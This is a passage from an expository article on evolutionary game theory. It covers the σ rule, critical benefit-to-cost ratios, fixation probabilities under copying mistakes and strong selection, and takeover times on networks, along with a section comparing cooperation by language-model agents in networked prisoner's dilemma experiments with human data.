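| Heterogeneous, reshuffled | 32.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 8.9 |

On the fixed lattice, the model's agents differed from one another only slightly more than chance alone would produce. Their spread was 6.9 points, compared with the 6.4 expected if every agent had tossed the same weighted coin in each of 51 rounds. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that independent choices around a common average can largely explain the students' variation on the lattice too, but the students' spread was about two and a half times what coin tosses would produce.

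The model's decision rules also differed from the students'. Its response to neighbours' cooperation was often steeper and nonlinear. On the fixed lattice, its probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from the students' by about 40 percentage points at the same level of neighbourhood cooperation, and after a defection its response ran in the opposite direction from theirs. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data, but the decision rules still did not match.

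The early decline probably also has a different cause in the model than in the students. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the students' slow decline to learning over many rounds, but the model received information about only the previous round. A similar average is therefore poor evidence that a model would respond as people do if the payoffs or the network changed.

### Language models on other networks

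*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) repeated Rand's ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now well out of date. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of b/c and k. GPT-4 cooperated more in reshuffled groups than on a fixed ring, the opposite of what people did.

Han and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not adjust to the network is too strong for GPT-4. GPT-4 cooperated more on sparse rings with large benefits, and in the 2024 preprint of the study it tended to establish cooperation when b/c was at least k. It also defected more as the researchers replaced its cooperative neighbours with defectors.

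*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) compared several network shapes, each with 50 agents running a small Llama model and an average of about four neighbours per agent. The prompt gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, so cooperation in the one-shot game would need σ above 2.5. A regular network of this size with four neighbours per agent has a σ of 1.56. But these agents could remember past moves and treat each neighbour differently, so the one-shot prediction does not strictly apply.

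The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, averaged over the rounds. A small-world network is a ring-like network with some links redirected at random.

| Network | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Small-world, 10 percent of links redirected | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Small-world, 50 percent of links redirected | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 46.9% |

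The ranking held up when Qiu repeated the runs with different random seeds, but its cause is unclear. Qiu argues that regular networks have tightly knit neighbourhoods that protect cooperators, while shortcuts expose them to distant defectors, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. Two neighbours of the same agent were linked to each other less often on the regular network than on either small-world network. The regular network also had shorter paths between agents than the small-world network with fewer redirected links.

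Personality had a much larger effect than network shape. In games between two agents, "feeling" types cooperated 76 percent of the time and "thinking" types 22 percent. On the scale-free network, giving the best-connected tenth of agents a cooperative personality raised cooperation from 43.8 to 67.5 percent, and giving them a competitive one lowered it to 28.0 percent. Part of this effect occurs because hubs play far more games than other agents. The personalities never changed or spread, so the simulations do not test selection.

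*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Its 50 GPT-4o agents followed strategies written in English, French or Hindi. These strategies spread by copying and changed by mutation over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network and was highest on scale-free ones, but it swung between extremes on complete networks and stars. Language also affected cooperation, and Hindi populations drifted towards defection. Because mutation kept introducing new strategies, this study also measured long-run cooperation rather than fixation.

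In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà programmed agents to imitate successful neighbours. Cooperation peaked at 80 percent, compared with 55 percent when the language model alone decided how to update. It was highest on small-world networks, whereas Qiu found the most cooperation on regular networks and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* found the most on scale-free ones. No single type of network therefore favoured cooperation among language-model agents across these studies.

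## What the single number captures and what it misses

The table compares the main networks under death-birth updating. Each network has 100 players except the last, whose values are limits as the number and size of its stars grow large.

| Network | σ | Critical ratio (b/c)* | Equivalent share of games with own strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 0.98 | −99 | 49.5% |
| Star | 1 | infinite | 50% |
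| Regular network, k = 10 | 1.18 | 12.25 | 54% |
| Regular network, k = 4 | 1.61 | 4.26 | 62% |
| Two equal stars, hub to hub | 2.30 | 2.54 | 70% |
| Ring | 2.92 | 2.04 | 74% |
| Very many stars, hubs in a ring | 5 | 1.5 | 83% |

The last column is σ/(σ + 1). Suppose that half the population cooperates and that everyone meets their own strategy in a share s of their games. Cooperators then earn sR + (1 − s)S and defectors earn (1 − s)T + sP. Cooperators earn more exactly when the σ rule holds with σ = s/(1 − s), which makes s the value in the last column. The ordering therefore reflects how much more often players meet their own strategy than the other one. On the ring, selection acts as if about three games in four were between players of the same strategy.

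The actual shares of encounters may differ from these, because σ also depends on who competes with whom. Birth-death updating produces the same clusters on regular networks, for example, but its σ is just below 1.

### A direction without a size

σ shows which strategy is more likely to take over, but not by how much. The reason lies in the formula for a lone cooperator's chance in the donation game with averaged payoffs:

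ρ_C = 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂].

The critical ratio is t₂ divided by t₃ − t₁, so it stays the same if both are ten times as large, even though the effect of selection changes.

Two joined stars and a square grid, each with 100 players, show how much this matters. The last two columns give a lone cooperator's chance of taking over when c = 1 and δ = 0.001. A neutral newcomer's chance is 0.01.

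| Network | t₂ | t₃ − t₁ | Critical ratio | Chance if b = 3 | Chance if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars, hub to hub | 4.78 | 1.88 | 2.54 | 0.010004 | 0.01007 |
| Square grid | 98 | 23 | 4.26 | 0.00986 | 0.01066 |

At b = 3, the stars favour cooperation and the grid does not, but at b = 10 the grid raises a cooperator's chance of fixation about nine times as much as the stars do. The grid becomes the better network for cooperation once b/c passes 4.4, although its σ is lower. On the stars, payoffs matter only when one of the two hubs updates, because a leaf has only its hub to copy, while on the grid payoffs can matter in every update.

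McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, found the same kind of reversal between two irregular 50-player networks with summed payoffs. With b = 10 and c = 1, both networks favour cooperation, and the one with the higher critical ratio favours it more strongly. They were criticising the common practice of treating the population with the larger σ as better for cooperation.

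Ranking networks by critical ratio is reliable for regular networks of equal size. They all have t₂ = N − 2, so a lower critical ratio always means a larger boost. For irregular networks, the remedy needs no extra calculation, since calculating the critical ratio already gives both of its parts.

A newcomer's starting position can also affect its chance of fixation. In the donation game on a regular network, the first-order effect of selection is the same wherever the cooperator starts. McAvoy and Hauert (2015) show in *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* that this does not hold in general for other games or for stronger selection. They used a snowdrift game with R = 5, S = 3, T = 7 and P = 0 on two networks of 12 players with three neighbours each, the Frucht network and the Tietze network. Both have σ = 1.5, like every regular network of that size and degree.

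On the Tietze network with δ = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.378 from one position and 0.419 from another. On the Frucht network with δ = 1, the best starting positions are the three that are not part of a triangle. The σ rule gives the right direction, since 1.5 × 5 + 3 exceeds 7, but it does not distinguish between starting positions.

Even when all positions are equivalent, two networks with the same σ can give a lone cooperator different chances of taking over. McAvoy and Hauert compared the two possible networks of six players with three neighbours each. One consists of two triangles with links between matching corners. The other has two groups of three, with each player linked only to the three players in the opposite group. Under birth-death updating with δ = 0.1, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over in the same snowdrift game is 0.163 on the first network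 and 0.172 on the second. A neutral newcomer's chance is 0.167, so a cooperator does worse than a neutral newcomer on the first network and better on the second.

### When payoffs depend on position

The σ rule assumes that every pair of neighbours plays the same game. This describes primate grooming fairly well, since an animal with more partners spends more time grooming. It does not describe a vampire bat sharing one meal or a researcher dividing a working week among several collaborations. In those cases the helper produces a single benefit b at a single cost c, and each of its k neighbours receives b/k.

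On a regular network, the difference is only one of scale, because everyone divides by the same k. On an irregular network, the game between two neighbours depends on how many neighbours each has. If a hub has 50 neighbours and one of them has no other neighbour, the hub gives that neighbour b/50 and receives all of b in return.

McAvoy and Wakeley replace σ with two coefficients for each ordered pair of neighbours. The long-run share of cooperators is then

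1/2 + (δ/2) × the sum over all pairs of [K₁(R − P) + K₂(S − T)],

apart from terms in δ² and higher. If all pairs play the same game, R − P and S − T are the same throughout and can be taken outside the sum. What remains is the σ rule, with σ equal to the total of the K₁ values divided by the total of the K₂ values. If the payoffs differ between pairs, no such simplification is possible, and the answer depends on which pairs have the large coefficients.

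On the two joined stars from the table above, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio depends strongly on the kind of help. When mistakes are rare and players add up their payoffs, the ratio is 1.14 if a cooperator gives each neighbour a separate benefit and bears a separate cost for each, but 0.10 if it divides a single benefit among them. In the second case, selection can favour an act that costs the helper up to ten times the total benefit to everyone else.

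This odd result comes from the hubs. When one star cooperates and the other defects, the cooperating hub receives a full benefit from each of its 49 leaves and incurs a single cost. This payoff is so large that the other hub is much more likely than usual to copy it. With separate benefits, the cooperating hub incurs 50 costs, which offset most of what it receives.

McAvoy and Wakeley found the same effect on a less contrived network of 50 players, grown by attaching newcomers preferentially to well-connected players. With b = 0.9 and c = 1, selection favours those who divide a single benefit if copying mistakes are rare, but not on a random network without such dominant hubs. This shows that a critical ratio calculated for one kind of help does little to predict when selection favours the other. I would not read it as evidence that wasteful generosity spreads in real societies, because the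 effect depends on hubs collecting very large total payoffs and neighbours copying them as a result.

### Copying mistakes

A network has a different σ for each rate of copying mistakes. Let u be the probability that a player who updates adopts a random strategy instead of copying. Without selection, the strategies of two neighbours on a large ring then have some correlation λ, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they match no more often than by chance. Each act of copying passes on a fraction 1 − u of the correlation, so the correlation at any distance is 1 − u times the average of those one step nearer and one step farther. The solution is λ² at two steps, λ³ at three steps and so on, with

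λ = [1 − √(u(2 − u))]/(1 − u).

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's rival is two steps away. The cooperator's extra cost is therefore proportional to c(1 − λ²). Its own neighbours are one step away, while the rival's are one and three steps away, so its extra help is proportional to b(λ − λ³)/2. Cooperation pays if b/c exceeds 2/λ, which corresponds to

σ = (2 + λ)/(2 − λ).

| Updates that adopt a random strategy | σ on a large ring | Critical ratio |
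|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| 5% | 2.13 | 2.76 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.31 | 7.46 |

If one update in five is random, the ring is no better for cooperation than a large square grid without random updates, because random updates break up the clusters that give cooperators their advantage.

The star has no such advantage. When the hub chooses among its leaves, the benefit cancels out for any mix of strategies, so σ stays at 1 for every u.

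On irregular networks with a divided benefit, mistakes can change whether selection favours cooperators. In McAvoy and Wakeley's example with b = 0.9, selection turns slightly against cooperators as mistakes become more common. On their random network with b = 5, selection favours both divided and separate benefits when mistakes are rare, and favours separate benefits more, but the order reverses at a slightly higher mistake rate. On some of these networks, raising the mistake rate u first hurts cooperators and then helps them, before selection loses all influence as u approaches 1.

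Fixation probabilities are also less useful when mistakes are frequent, because using them means assuming that each newcomer takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. In games where the two strategies coexist for a long time, mistakes must be extremely rare for this to hold, and McAvoy and Wakeley note that the permitted rate falls exponentially with population size.

### Stronger selection

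σ is derived under weak selection, the limit in which payoffs barely matter. Outside that limit, no known method computes fixation probabilities efficiently on every network, a point for which Wang and colleagues cite Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015). A direct calculation has to follow every arrangement of strategies, about 10³⁰ of them for 100 players, while the weak-selection calculation needs only the 4,950 pairs of players.

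The ring is simple enough to solve exactly at any strength, and it provides an example in which strong selection reverses the verdict of σ. Take 20 players who add up their payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 10, S = −1, T = 22 and P = 0. Cooperation requires σ above 2.3, and this ring has σ = 2.6. With fitness e^(δ × payoff), the exact chances of taking over are:

| Strength of selection (δ) | Lone cooperator | Lone defector |
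|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.131 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.498 |

The contests at the edge of a long block explain the change. When the defector at the edge updates, the cooperator beside it earns 9 and the competing defector earns 0. When the cooperator at the edge updates, the defector beside it earns 22 and the competing cooperator earns 20. Under weak selection, the size of each lead matters, and the cooperator's lead of 9 outweighs the defector's lead of 2. Under strong selection, the higher earner nearly always wins, whatever the margin, so the edge is about equally likely to move either way. The outcome then depends on the shortest blocks, where defectors do better. For instance, two adjacent defectors earn 22 each and readily convert their neighbours, while a lone cooperator earns −2.

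In the donation game on a ring, this reversal cannot happen. The exact ratio with the same fitness function is

ρ_D/ρ_C = e^(δ[4c − (N − 4)(b − 2c)]),

so the threshold for beating the rival is the same at every strength of selection. A comparison with chance is less stable. With b = 3, c = 1 and 20 players, a lone cooperator's chance rises from 0.05 without selection to 0.12 at δ = 0.5, then falls to 0.04 at δ = 1.5. By then the lone cooperator usually disappears before it can form a block, though a lone defector is far less likely still to take over.

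Strong selection can also leave clusters of cooperators that neither grow nor disappear. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice that included diagonal neighbours and on a random regular network. Each player had eight neighbours and always copied the most successful one if that neighbour was doing better than the player. The payoffs were R = 1 and S = P = 0, with T between 1 and 2, and half the players cooperated at the start.

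The two networks would have the same σ under any update rule covered by both the σ theorem and the formula for regular networks. Under death-birth updating, that value is 1.29. Yet in the simulations at T = 1.6, 43 percent of the players on the lattice still cooperated after 100 rounds, compared with roughly 0.1 percent on the random network. Cooperation on the lattice collapsed to about 0.02 percent when T was increased to near 5/3.

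The few cooperators that survived on the lattice formed rectangles of at least three by three. In a three-by-three block, the central cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and the most successful defector outside earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, defectors copy the cooperators on the sides and the block grows. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stops growing but survives, because every other member touches the central cooperator, which still earns more than any defector.

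On the random network, the typical survivor was a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperated. These eight keep copying the central cooperator, and the defectors beyond them have no reason to switch because the neighbours they see earn only 1.

Always copying the best neighbour violates the σ theorem's smoothness assumption, so these simulations do not contradict the theorem. They show that two networks with the same size and degree can differ greatly once small payoff differences become decisive. The local shapes a network allows then matter more than how often cooperators meet on average.

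### How long a takeover takes

A strategy can be likely to take over a population and still need an impractically long time to do so. The ring has the highest σ of any regular network, but takeover on it is slow. By the formula of Altrock and colleagues, if each of 100 people reconsidered their strategy once a week, a neutral takeover of a ring would take 32 years on average, compared with less than two years in a well-mixed population. Weak selection changes these times only slightly.

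The time until one type takes over can also depend on where a newcomer starts, even when the newcomer's chance of success does not. McAvoy and Hauert placed a newcomer with twice the fitness of everyone else on the Frucht network, under birth-death updating. Its chance of taking over is the same from all 12 positions, but the average time until one type occupies the whole network differs for each.

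Some of the delay can come at the very end. Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation location in structured populations*, studied which position is last to adopt the new strategy when newcomers have a fixed fitness and the population follows birth-death updating. It tends to be one that rarely receives a neighbour's strategy. On a star, it is always a leaf. A leaf can receive the new strategy only from the hub, so the hub must already have it when the last leaf changes.

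Their formula for this last stage gives about 9,800 updates on a neutral star of 100 players and 99 in a well-mixed population of the same size. The hub passes its strategy to any given leaf so rarely that waiting for one leaf to change takes about as long as an entire takeover in the well-mixed population. Under death-birth updating, this particular delay disappears because every leaf updates as often as every other player and can copy only the hub.

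There is no comparable general formula for how long cooperation takes to take over a large irregular network. The Framingham network's critical ratio of 7.96 does not indicate whether a takeover among its 5,253 people would need years or millennia.

### The case for an exact benchmark

In some simulations, the predictions of weak selection hold at moderate selection strengths. Allen and colleagues found this with a fitness cost of 2.5 percent, as described in the first section. McAvoy and Wakeley tested their method on networks of 50 players at δ = 0.05, simulating each case for 100 million generations. The measured effects of selection were close to the predicted ones across a wide range of mistake rates, and closer at δ = 0.01. They describe their results at higher strengths as "qualitatively robust".

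This is good evidence for the donation-type games in those tests. It is weaker evidence for games like the one in the ring example, where large payoff differences favor one strategy and small ones favor the other. In such games, the prediction of which strategy is favored depends on the sum of these differences, but their relative sizes stop mattering as selection strengthens.

Wang and colleagues argue for the theory mainly because it identifies which outcomes follow from known ingredients and which can only be found by simulation. Speed is a weaker argument, since they report that the largest networks with exact solutions have about 5,000 players, while an ordinary laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000. They also expect exact results for regular networks to remain useful as a baseline, because a researcher who adds a new mechanism to such a network can attribute any departure from the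 known threshold to that mechanism. The exact formula for finite networks was useful in a similar way, because it showed that population size alone explained why cooperators in early simulations needed a benefit-to-cost ratio somewhat above k.
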